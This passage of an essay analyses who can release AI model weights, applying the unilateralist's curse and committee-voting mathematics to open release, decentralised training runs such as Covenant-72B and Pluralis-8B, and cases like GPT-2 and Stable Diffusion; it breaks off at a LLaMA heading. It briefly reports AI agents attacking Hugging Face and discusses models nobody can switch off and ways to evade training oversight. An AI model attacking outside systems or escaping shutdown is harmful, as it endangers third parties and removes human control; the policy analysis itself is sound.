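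Decentralization partly prevents a single developer from deciding which values everyone's AI models have. Brooks reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025. But most people will probably use whichever model comes with their phone or their school's software, so the original developer's choices will still reach many of them.

Removing a model's safeguards can also be either kind of decision. A novelist who does it to write a violent scene affects hardly anyone else, but doing it to a model that could help make a pandemic virus endangers people who have never used the model. Which kind it is depends mainly on what the model can do, which is why Amodei can welcome weaker open models and fear stronger ones. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default, but he accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release.

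Decentralists could object that extreme concentration would also bind everyone, perhaps permanently. Amodei fears that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain lasting military dominance. If open models prevented this, a release could protect the public from a decision nobody else could reverse. Open models would help most against a company that depends on paying customers, who could switch to them. They would help less against a government that trains a stronger model in secret, which Amodei thinks may be the most dangerous case. He would deny such governments advanced chips. Buterin had already objected that export controls require trusting one side and not the other, and he prefers limits that apply equally to everyone.

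### Closed laboratories also act alone

Closed laboratories also make decisions that put everyone at risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not published their weights. Developers decide for themselves when to train a more capable model and when to let customers use it, while outsiders bear part of the risk. Many of the developers' employees are uneasy about this. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 28 July in which 1,324 of them asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

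So keeping weights closed does not remove the unilateralist's curse, but it does let a company shut down a model that goes wrong, even if the company cannot undo the damage.

Closed laboratories act alone, but this is more a reason to make them decide together than to let everyone act alone. In the earlier example of five developers with a 58% chance of a mistaken release, adding ten equally careful outsiders raises the chance to about 93%, because the original five can still act as before. Requiring three of the original five to agree lowers it from 58% to about 3%. Open models may still limit the harm from a laboratory's mistake, as GLM 5.2 did for Hugging Face, but they gave Hugging Face no say in what OpenAI did.

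Long's proposal is meant to give participants such a say. No participant would hold all of a model's weights, so removing its safeguards would require many participants to agree. But nobody could switch the model off alone either. It would keep running as long as enough participants left their machines on, and people who earned money from it would be reluctant to stop. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and regards it as the most significant long-term risk of his approach.

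Buterin criticises other supporters of decentralized AI for neglecting defence. He argues that spreading AI widely might prevent one particular group from ruling the world, but that while attack remains easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power by offering protection. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, so that they have a reason to secure it. If convinced that this was not enough, he would equip industrial AI hardware to stop working unless three international bodies all approved its use every week. The aim would be to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Any one of the three bodies could then stop the hardware for everyone, including the armed forces that Buterin expects ordinary regulation to exempt.

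## When is it better that anyone can act than that someone can forbid?

Buterin's proposed off switch could protect people from a dangerous AI system, but a single mistaken body could also use it to stop beneficial work. Any rule about who may act involves the same trade-off, because making people less likely to publish a model they should have withheld usually makes them more likely to withhold one they should have published. The formula for the unilateralist's curse counts only bad releases, so it isn't enough to decide how many people should be free to publish.

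### Second chances and second checks

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organising people who all make mistakes. In a polyarchy, any member can approve a project alone, just as any firm in a market can launch a product that other firms have turned down. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it.

In their simplest case, two evaluators each approve a given project with probability p. In the polyarchy, the second evaluator considers whatever the first rejects, so the project goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p. In the hierarchy, both must approve it, so the probability is p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

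The difference between the two probabilities is 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that the evaluators disagree. When they agree, both systems make the same decision, so the choice between the systems depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth doing on average. Sah and Stiglitz show that this depends on what share of projects are good, how much a good project gains and a bad one loses, and which mistake the evaluators make more often. If half the projects are good and a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy does better when an evaluator is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, and worse when the reverse is true.

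### Five developers and one controller

Suppose that releasing a model is worth either +1 or −1 to the public, and that everybody who judges it makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. A single controller then gets the decision wrong 15.9% of the time in each direction. The results for five equally good judges depend on how many of them must approve:

| Who must approve | Bad model released | Good model withheld |
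|---|---|---|
| One controller | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two of five | 18% | 0.3% |
| Any three of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Any four of five | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

When any of the five can release a model alone, the public almost never misses a good one, because all five would have to misjudge it. Compared with the controller, the five free actors release about 16 more good models out of every 100 good candidates, and about 42 more bad models out of every 100 bad ones. If g is the share of candidates that are good, and the stakes are equal, the free actors do better when

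0.16g > 0.42(1 − g)

which means that g must be more than about 73%. A three-of-five vote beats the controller on both errors, and free actors do better than the vote only if about 95% of candidates are good.

Nobody has measured this share for AI models, but it is probably above 73% for the ordinary models that people share every day, most of which are useful to somebody and could do little damage. With equal stakes, it would make sense to let anyone publish them rather than ask a single controller. The stakes are not always equal, however. If a bad release does more harm than a good one does good, the required share rises quickly:

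| Harm of a bad release, relative to the gain from a good one | Share of good candidates at which free actors beat one controller | Share at which they beat a three-of-five vote |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73% | 95% |
| 2 times | 84% | 97% |
| 10 times | 96% | 99.4% |
| 100 times | 99.6% | 99.94% |

If only half the candidates for release are good, letting any of five actors release them has worse results than banning all releases once the harm from a bad release is more than 1.7 times the gain from a good one.

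These figures assume that greater harm is no easier to notice in advance. If people can see the greater harm, free actors do much better. At V* = −3, where the harm is three times the gain and the estimates reflect this, five free actors release a bad model in only 0.7% of cases, and they do better than the controller even if only 9% of candidates are good. The case for control is therefore strongest when a release could do great harm that the people judging it would probably miss. In this respect, a model with an obvious and terrible use is less of a problem than one with a dangerous ability that no test has found, at least while everyone with the weights means well.

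### How many approvals are enough

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many committee members should have to approve a project. The number should rise if more of the proposed projects are bad or if a bad project does more harm.

In the example with five judges, a good model is about 5.3 times as likely as a bad one to win any given judge's approval. Each approval therefore multiplies the odds that a model is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by 5.3. If half the candidates are good, a vote of three to two, a net of one approval, gives odds of 5.3 to 1, which justifies a release if the possible harm is up to 5.3 times the gain. A vote of four to one gives odds of about 149 to 1, so four approvals are enough until the harm reaches 149 times the gain, and beyond that all five judges should agree.

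The same calculation shows why free release can go so wrong. A model is released even if only one judge favours it and four oppose it, when the odds are 149 to 1 that it is bad.

Larger committees need more approvals, but from a smaller proportion of their members. When the harm is ten times the gain, a committee of five needs four approvals and a committee of eleven needs seven. Sah and Stiglitz also find that the best rule moves towards a simple majority as members get better at judging, provided they are equally prone to both errors.

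A committee can take more work because all its members evaluate every project, whereas a polyarchy stops at the first approval and a hierarchy at the first refusal. Five organisations could reasonably spend weeks testing a model that might help someone attack a power grid, but doing this for every model that drafts legal documents would be wasteful.

The vote's 3% error rate also assumes that the judges err independently. If half the variance in their errors is shared, a three-of-five vote is wrong about 11% of the time in each direction. The vote still does better than the controller, while five free actors would release a bad model 41% of the time.

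The example may also make the single controller look too good, because it assumes the controller is always as good a judge as everyone else. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralised system. The public might get an unusually wise controller and then an unusually poor one. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure polyarchies and pure hierarchies are both usually inefficient.

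### A higher bar instead of a vote

Developers might not need a vote if each of them required stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which the true values of possible actions are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should act only if it estimates an action's value to be above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1.

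Suppose the five developers in the example set their bar for release at 1 instead of zero. They then release a bad model 11% of the time and withhold a good one 3% of the time. Both error rates are lower than the controller's, even though the developers don't talk to each other, but the vote still releases fewer bad models.

In a 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion about firms. They find that members of a polyarchy set a stricter standard than members of a hierarchy, because nobody will check their approvals and because some of the projects they see have already failed elsewhere. In one example with equal stakes, the stricter standard reverses the usual advice, and the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good. But errors in judging projects have a maximum size in that example, so each firm can set a bar that no bad project can pass. A developer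 cannot set such a bar if a dangerous model can look entirely safe.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers perfectly rational actors who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. Each knows that its choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others have presumably judged the paper harmful, which is a reason to stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think of the paper, so their silence is no longer evidence that the paper is harmful. An actor who favours publication then has a reason to publish.

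The essay's solution is for actors who favour publication to leave the decision partly to chance. With fifteen actors whose judgements are right 75% of the time, each actor in favour should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of being published, compared with 99% if all the actors followed their own judgement, and a beneficial one has about an 18% chance of remaining unpublished. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

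This is much better than naive behaviour, but developers would need a good idea of how many others could act and how reliable they were, and would need to trust them to show the same restraint. A developer that ignored the calculation could still release a model alone.

### The power to block

If all five developers must agree to a release, the two error rates under free release are swapped. The developers publish a bad model about once in 10,000 cases, but they withhold a good one 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays.

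If three bodies could each forbid an action, and each judged as well as the controller above, they would wrongly stop a good action about 40% of the time. Vetoes can therefore do a lot of damage even if nobody abuses them. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies this to online discussion. A reviewer who censors a post that the other reviewers think is fine is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes a post that everyone else thinks is harmful. Davis says he sometimes suspects that people who cite the curse to justify censorship really want to protect an interest group's power. A commenter replied that reviewers can avoid the problem by voting.

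People can usually reverse a decision to block a model, unlike a decision to release it. Suppose that five developers must all agree, and that they reconsider a rejected model every quarter with fresh, independent errors. Within a year, they would approve a good model about 89% of the time and a bad one about 0.04% of the time. The veto would then mostly delay good models. If one member has a settled objection, however, the delay could last indefinitely, and even a short delay can be harmful if people need the model now. Sah and Stiglitz note that delay can also reduce a project's value because competitors act first.

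A veto is also harder to organise than free release. Free actors need not tell each other anything, but somebody who blocks a project must inform everyone who might otherwise carry it out, as Sah and Stiglitz point out in their earlier paper. Those people must then obey. A commenter on Davis's post observes that a United Nations veto often fails to prevent an action because one or more countries can go ahead anyway. If four AI companies give each other a veto and a fifth stays outside, the four can stop one another but not the fifth. They would bear most of the veto's burden and get little protection from it.

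### The record of people who acted alone

Many advances came from people who ignored the objections of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had followed their principle of conformity in the past, the world might not be better off. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought the leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept the papers secret.

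Hornbein (2020) gives this concession more weight in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*. He points out that the 2013 version of the paper also discussed Galileo, who on the same principle should have obeyed the Church and given up his work on the Earth's motion around the Sun. Hornbein argues that people who want to act alone already face enough resistance. They may feel pressure to conform, or loyalty to friends, and opponents may punish them with anything from prison to a loss of funding. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard, and he thinks a general rule of conformity would only slow progress further.

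His own examples of beneficial unilateralists are a mixed group. Harriet Tubman helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis. Both were resisting oppressors rather than overruling well-meaning colleagues who judged the public good differently. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, so his case supports the power to stop something at least as much as the power to start it. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to disinfect their hands, fits better because many of them honestly thought he was wrong, but one hospital could try his method and abandon it if it failed.

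A commenter on Hornbein's essay raises a similar doubt about Galileo and Ellsberg. The commenter does not share the Church's ethical views, and so would not accept its judgement of the common good. The commenter adds that most of the people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in the actions the papers exposed. If so, their silence was poor evidence about the common good. Discounting such people's judgement helps to defend the principle of conformity in theory but makes it harder to use, because a would-be unilateralist must decide which objectors to take seriously. The same question arises when a company with a profitable closed model warns others against open release.

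Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need particular caution, but he believes that people there already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* is a good counterexample. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the magazine's staff thought secrecy let a small security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. They recognised that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb, but decided that weakening the secrecy was worth the risk. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. The four governments that had kept the secret also benefited from keeping it, so their agreement was weaker evidence for secrecy than agreement among four disinterested parties.

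Among their replies to the historical objection, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more spectacular. This is plausible, although nobody has counted the cases. They also argue that the curse could have been beneficial overall in the past, when scholars were too deferential, and still be harmful now. Scientists today win prizes for original work and for publishing first, so the curse may have much less timidity to offset.

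Bostrom and colleagues' remaining reply is that Ellsberg might have won an imaginary vote that included the American public, which had to live with the consequences of the war. But a wider vote can also favour restraint. They describe a case in which two of the three people able to act favour the action, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. A vote among AI developers could go wrong in the same way, because the developers bear only a small part of the risk.

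In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often keep the curse under control. His example is a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria, though a computer predicts side effects. The researcher should pass it on anyway, because a drug goes through many later stages designed to find dangers. Similarly, most entrepreneurs will fail, but society benefits when many try. In both cases one optimist can start something, and other people can still stop it before it does much damage.

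Armstrong thinks the curse matters most with rare but extreme risks, weak regulation or new technology. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, whose designer should have taken much more care because governments in the 1920s were badly prepared to control pollution. He expected future AI to involve all three problems. Released model weights go straight to the public, with no later stage, like a drug trial, where someone else can reject them. Armstrong also argues that small companies need to worry less than large ones, because a regulator can more easily withdraw a small company's product after a problem appears. But no regulator can recall copies of open weights, so a small developer needs to be as careful as a large one before releasing a model that could be dangerous.

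## Who can release a model trained by an open network?

Armstrong's advice assumes that a developer decides whether to publish its model. When strangers train a model together over the internet, it is less clear who decides. A run that anyone can join may leave dozens of people able to publish the model, or only one, depending on how many end up with a complete copy of the weights.

Somebody must choose the model's design and training data, admit participants and judge their work. A company that trains a model in its own data centre does all of this itself. Two runs in 2026 divided the work differently. Covenant-72B, which appeared in March, gave every participant the whole model. Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis trained with its Agora system in May and June, gave each participant only one slice of it.

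| Decision | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's design and training data | The organisers | Pluralis |
| Who may take part | Anyone with suitable machines | Anyone whom Pluralis's admission service accepts |
| Whose work counts | A validator program scores the updates | Pluralis's machines average the updates, and machines that fail repeatedly drop out |
| Who holds all the weights | Every participant | Pluralis |
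| Who can publish them | Any participant | Pluralis |

### When everyone has the whole model

In each round of the Covenant run, each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps on their own share of the data, which took about 20 minutes. They uploaded only the largest changes, compressed to less than a hundredth of the full size, and saved the rest to add to later uploads. Exchanging and combining the updates took about 70 seconds, so the chips were training nearly 95% of the time.

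The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power to AI projects. Because rewards attract cheats, Lidin and colleagues had the validator test updates on two small sets of data, only one of which the participant was supposed to have trained on. An update that helped more with the other set received a negative score, because the participant had probably copied somebody else's work. The software also scaled updates by their size so that no single participant could dominate the result.

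Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. The first version of Psyche Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing among four answers.

On average about 24 participants were active at a time, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each needed the current weights to train, so each could have saved a copy and put it online without asking anyone. Even a participant whose work the validator rejected could have done this, because a low score only kept an update out of the shared model.

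Participants could also have published the model before the organisers considered it finished. They received a new version about every 21 minutes, and the organisers did the final fine-tuning themselves after the joint run ended. Developers usually do much of their safety training at this stage, so a model published early would probably lack that training. In this case, the possibility of early publication made little difference because the organisers published intermediate versions anyway.

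The number of people who can release a model matters a great deal if the model is dangerous. Suppose that 70 people hold a model whose release would be worth −2 in Bostrom and colleagues' formula. A single developer would have a 2.3% chance of mistakenly publishing it, but the chance that at least one of the 70 would do so is 80%. The true figure would probably be lower, since participants share much of their evidence and many would never think of publishing on their own. But they would have joined a project that promised an open model, so they would hardly be cautious.

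Admitting only approved participants reduces the number of people who can publish the model, but each may still have a full copy. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) says that most collaborative training gives participants full copies, which leaves the model open to anyone who wants to take it.

### When each participant has one slice

Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and took 40 days to train. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, each containing several consecutive layers. Every piece of text passed through one machine in each stage. The last stage measured how badly the model had predicted the text. Corrections then travelled back along the same route, and each machine adjusted only the layers it held.

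Several machines held the same slice, and their weights drifted apart as they trained on different text. To keep the weights close, the machines averaged 5% of them every 20 steps, taking a different 5% each time, so they averaged the whole slice every 400 steps.

Contributors supplied 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Even so, the system processed about 63% as much text per unit of computing capacity as a comparable data-centre run, and its prediction errors stayed close to those of a reference run on a dedicated cluster.

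Pluralis had saved copies of every part of the model, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Their description fits the contributors, who could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, kept four machines in each middle stage, and regularly saved the weights from its own machines. Toth and Oprisa's BlockTrain system is similar in that a coordinator assembled the separately trained parts into a complete model in their shared test.

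Pluralis also decided who could join, through a single admission service called the Authorizer. The service could check each machine's hardware, connection and software, and chose which slice the machine would train. It then issued a short-lived digital pass, which the machine needed to connect to the others. Pluralis could expel a participant by not renewing the pass. It limited the run to 60 contributors at a time. People at 612 internet addresses asked to join, and 208 of them got in at least once. Most refusals came when the run was full, so they don't suggest that Pluralis was turning away people it disliked. But since Pluralis could refuse anyone, the run was not strictly permissionless, although Pluralis describes it as permissionless.

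Pluralis could also have stopped the run by switching off its own machines. They ran the model's first and last stages, which all text had to pass through, and only they did the averaging. An early snapshot of Pluralis's public dashboard shows contributors supplying 8% of the computing power. Their share grew as more joined, but the first and last stages still accounted for about 30% of the total midway through the run. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and say their goal is a network without central direction.

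Although 176 people or organisations operated machines for Pluralis-8B, one company could decide whether to publish the model. Control over release was therefore closer to that of an ordinary developer with a lot of outside help than to that of the Covenant run. This arrangement may not last, because Pluralis has published Agora's code, and anyone who can gather enough hardware could start another network with different rules.

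### What "unextractable" models prove

Even if Pluralis or another organiser stopped holding the whole model, a participant might collect it by leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every slice. Long and colleagues try to prevent this by making slices from different times incompatible.

Suppose that one slice ends by multiplying its results by a matrix V, and the next slice begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. The network generates a random matrix T and its inverse, which cancel each other out:

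VU = (VT)(T⁻¹U)

The machine with the first slice replaces V with VT, the machine with the next slice replaces U with T⁻¹U, and both delete T. The model's output stays the same. But the network repeats this every so often with a new random matrix, and after a few repetitions an old copy of one slice no longer works with a new copy of the next.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two models with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters. With precautions against rounding errors, the models' performance barely changed. They then joined mismatched slices of the larger model. The combined model at first predicted text about as badly as an untrained one, and repairing it with further training took at least 60% of the computing needed to train an equally good model from scratch.

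These results suggest that slices from different times are of little use to a thief, but they do not prove that nobody can steal the model. Long and colleagues ran their tests on one machine, not over a real network, and did not test attacks that exploit timing or other leaks. They also describe an attack that needs far fewer resources, which works if the network processes identical inputs at the times when the attacker collects the slices. They consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent.

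The method also does nothing against someone who holds every slice at once. If a network has seven stages and assigns machines to them at random, a person with seven machines under seven names has a 0.6% chance of getting one machine in each stage. If that person can rejoin 200 times, the chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 71%. With 50 stages and 50 machines, the same approach would have almost no chance of working. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker controls far too few machines to cover every stage, which is more plausible for a huge model than for one the size of Pluralis-8B. A small network would need a way to tell that seven names belong to one person, which is easiest with the kind of central admission service that Pluralis eventually hopes to do without.

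Avraham and colleagues present unextractable weights as an extension of Agora, not as part of the Pluralis-8B run. If the method worked on a large network, it would greatly weaken the unilateralist's curse, because a release would need at least one willing person in every stage. If the 70 people from the earlier example were split into seven stages of ten, the chance that every stage had someone who mistakenly favoured a release worth −2 would be less than 1 in 60,000. When everyone has the whole model, the chance that at least one person favours it is 80%. For a release worth −1, splitting the model would lower the chance from near certainty to about 25%. The willing people would also have to find each other and save their slices at the same moment. The protection is weaker if participants make the same mistakes, because one misleading safety test could persuade people in every stage.

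Long and colleagues want unextractable weights mainly for commercial reasons. If someone can copy a model and run it elsewhere, participants can't charge for access to recover the cost of training it. Pluralis likewise hopes to combine the economics of closed models with the benefits of open source.

However, protection against release has a serious drawback. Long and colleagues accept that nobody could inspect the weights of such a model or disable it, and that this could help people run harmful services out of reach of the authorities. They suggest that a varied group of participants jointly monitor the model, enforce rules on its use and publish continuous measurements. This would rely on people who earn money from the model to restrict it, a difficulty Long raised in his earlier essay on the No-Off Problem.

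### How far behind the networks are

A common estimate of the computing that a training run requires is six operations for each parameter and each token:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
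| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B therefore used roughly a thousandth as much computing as the largest published estimates for frontier models. Each round combined the work of at most 20 participants, most with about eight chips each. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model, on 16,384 chips, according to Avraham and colleagues.

The largest run in the table is about eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which took place some fifteen months earlier, in late 2024. At that rate, the networks would take a little over four years to grow a thousandfold. But two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and the leading companies' runs will grow in the meantime too.

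Avraham and colleagues give a technical reason to expect further growth. If a model's layers become twice as wide, each stage does about four times as much computing but sends only twice as much data. Slow internet connections should therefore hold back large models less than small ones. Their longest public test of this argument reached only 8.6 billion parameters, and the argument doesn't cover where the extra chips would come from.

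Volunteers supplied the scientific computing project Folding@home with about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, according to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They warn that training AI is a very different kind of work, so the figure shows only roughly how much hardware volunteers might offer. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any method that makes the networks more efficient.

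Kryś and colleagues estimated that startups working on decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Prime Intellect was aiming for models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. Covenant-72B appeared a few months after that date and was about as good as a model from 2023.

A network could avoid most of the cost by starting from someone else's open weights. Kryś and colleagues think the later stages of training are especially suited to slow connections because they need less communication. An early attempt, INTELLECT-2, seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, although it is unclear whether decentralised training was the cause. If such efforts improve, networks could soon produce models close to the best open ones. But whoever published the original weights would already have made the most important release, and the network would be one more group modifying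 that model.

### Oversight of training

Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training in which one organisation coordinates many sites, and "decentralised" for community training with no central coordinator. Policy discussions often confuse the two. Distributed training mainly helps large companies grow, whereas decentralised training could leave governments with nobody to regulate. According to Kryś and colleagues, no system was fully decentralised in 2025.

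Governments can usually notice a very large training run, because a single site may use more than 100 megawatts of electricity. A developer could make its run less conspicuous by dividing the work among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a small job. Kryś and colleagues point out that INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, so the traffic between sites may not reveal much. Unless the providers compare records, they could fail to notice that the jobs belong to the same run.

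This is more worrying for secret runs than for open ones. A network that wants strangers to join has to advertise, and Pluralis even published live information about its machines and their locations online. But a company that wants to avoid attention could use similar methods to hide a much larger run.

Rules based on the amount of computing used in training do not yet cover the networks either. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the estimate for Covenant-72B. Exempting the networks is probably reasonable at their present size, since better models are already available to everyone. It would be less reasonable if a network started from a powerful open model and added a dangerous ability with relatively little further training.

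Stopping a model is harder than noticing it. Kryś and colleagues argue that even after a developer publishes a model's weights, running it at scale still requires specialised hardware, most of it in data centres where a government can intervene. A network of home computers might not need those data centres. Pluralis sees this as an advantage. One reason it gives for supporting ordinary graphics cards is that a government could revoke contracts for cloud chips.

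The runs of 2026 would have been much easier to stop. A government could have halted Pluralis-8B by ordering one company to stop. Covenant-72B would have been harder to halt, because its participants had the weights and could have continued under new organisers. But they exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and would have needed a replacement if Cloudflare had refused to serve them.

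### Harm before release

Training Covenant-72B or Pluralis-8B was unlikely to harm outsiders directly. Both models learned mainly by predicting text from web pages, which does not involve acting on anyone else's computer. The risk is greater when a model learns or is tested by carrying out tasks with software tools or internet access. A network that trained agents could cause the same kind of harm as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, perhaps from hundreds of home computers whose owners did not know what the agents were doing.

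Participants could also tamper with a model during training in ways that harm its later users. Covenant's validator looked for updates that improved the model's predictions, but a hidden fault might not make those predictions worse. Agora's admission service could check that participants were running unmodified software, which makes tampering harder but requires everyone to trust Pluralis.

Open networks also make it harder for anyone to require safety testing before a release. Any participant in a run like Covenant's can test the current version of the model, but cannot make the others wait for the results before they publish it. Pluralis could test its model and delay the release. If no one held all the weights, outsiders and participants could test the model only by sending it requests and studying the answers. If they found something alarming, they would have to persuade enough participants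 to turn off their machines.

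## Has one developer's release ever decided the matter for the others?

The open training runs of 2026 produced models weaker than those people could already download, so it mattered little who could publish them. Some releases by ordinary developers have mattered much more because they gave the public a capability that others were still withholding, whether from caution or for profit. Five well-known cases are GPT-2, Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Only Stable Diffusion led to well-documented, large-scale harm, and one of its later versions is the closest of these cases to the unilateralist's curse.

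### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so at first it published only a version with less than a tenth of the parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, watching for misuse in between. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce and publish the full model, but it hoped to gain time for a discussion of the risks.

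By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had published a full-sized copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained one with free computing time from Google and announced that he would publish it on 1 July. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI staff and others. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he argued that someone would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. That argument would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless, so his restraint was weak evidence that the model was dangerous. His copy also turned out to be less capable than the original.

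Two days after OpenAI's August update, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own full-sized copy. Training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that secrecy offered little protection because many others could do the same. They also argued that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

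It isn't surprising that somebody published. If six groups each judged the release independently, and its value was −1 in Bostrom and colleagues' formula, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would publish. If the release made no difference, the chance would be 98%. So the fact that one group published when the others did not doesn't show that it made a mistake.

Later events suggest that it didn't. OpenAI published the full model in November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this showed only that such misuse was possible. The copy also didn't clearly cause OpenAI to publish. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan, even though other developers had published larger models since August. Gokaslan and Cohen gave the public a model of this size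 about eleven weeks earlier than OpenAI did.

Some of the harm that OpenAI feared later appeared with a different model. In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, which set out to make open equivalents of OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. It released GPT-J in 2021. Two years later the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool that criminals could buy to write fraudulent emails, which reportedly ran on GPT-J. The lack of misuse in GPT-2's first nine months was therefore good evidence about GPT-2, but a poor guide to how people would misuse the stronger text generators that followed.

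### Stable Diffusion

By the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Google could both generate realistic pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI gradually admitted users to its DALL·E 2 service from a waiting list and blocked violent and sexual requests. Google would not publish the code for its Imagen model or offer a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and the pornography and racist stereotypes in the model's training data.

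On 22 August the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with academic researchers in Munich and the New York company Runway. The model ran on a gaming computer, and users could switch off its filter for sexual images by changing a little code. Five weeks later OpenAI ended its waiting list. It credited improvements in its safety systems, though competition was probably part of the reason. But neither OpenAI nor Google published its weights in response.

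Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive at the time, told *The Verge* that only a very small percentage of uses would be harmful, and that users were responsible for acting legally and ethically. He may well have been right about the percentage. But he and Google disagreed at least partly about how much harm to accept in return for wide access, and Stability also hoped to build a business on the model's popularity, so better evidence about misuse might not have changed his decision.

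The harm was still serious. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders could make such images on their own computers, where no company could monitor or block them. Researchers at Stanford University and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, linked this kind of material mainly to Stable Diffusion and models derived from it.

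The model also had benefits. Artists could adapt it to their own style without paying for each picture, and researchers could change how it worked. In 2023, for example, researchers at Stanford published ControlNet, which lets an artist specify the pose or outline for a picture. But these benefits went mostly to people who were not harmed.

The closest match to the unilateralist's curse came two months after the first release. Stability had been holding back version 1.5, and its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, wrote that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to prevent illegal uses. Runway also had the weights and published them on 20 October. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove the model, then withdrew the request. In November Stability published version 2.0 after filtering sexual images out of the training data, but people could keep using 1.5. David Thiel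 of Stanford wrote a year later that models based on 1.5 were still the most popular for generating explicit images.

One company was therefore able to override another's caution, and a safer later version could not undo the release. But the two companies disagreed about who deserved credit for the model, so their motives may have been partly commercial. The harm also might not have been much smaller if Runway had waited, because version 1.4 was already public and could do much the same.

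### The LLaMA leak

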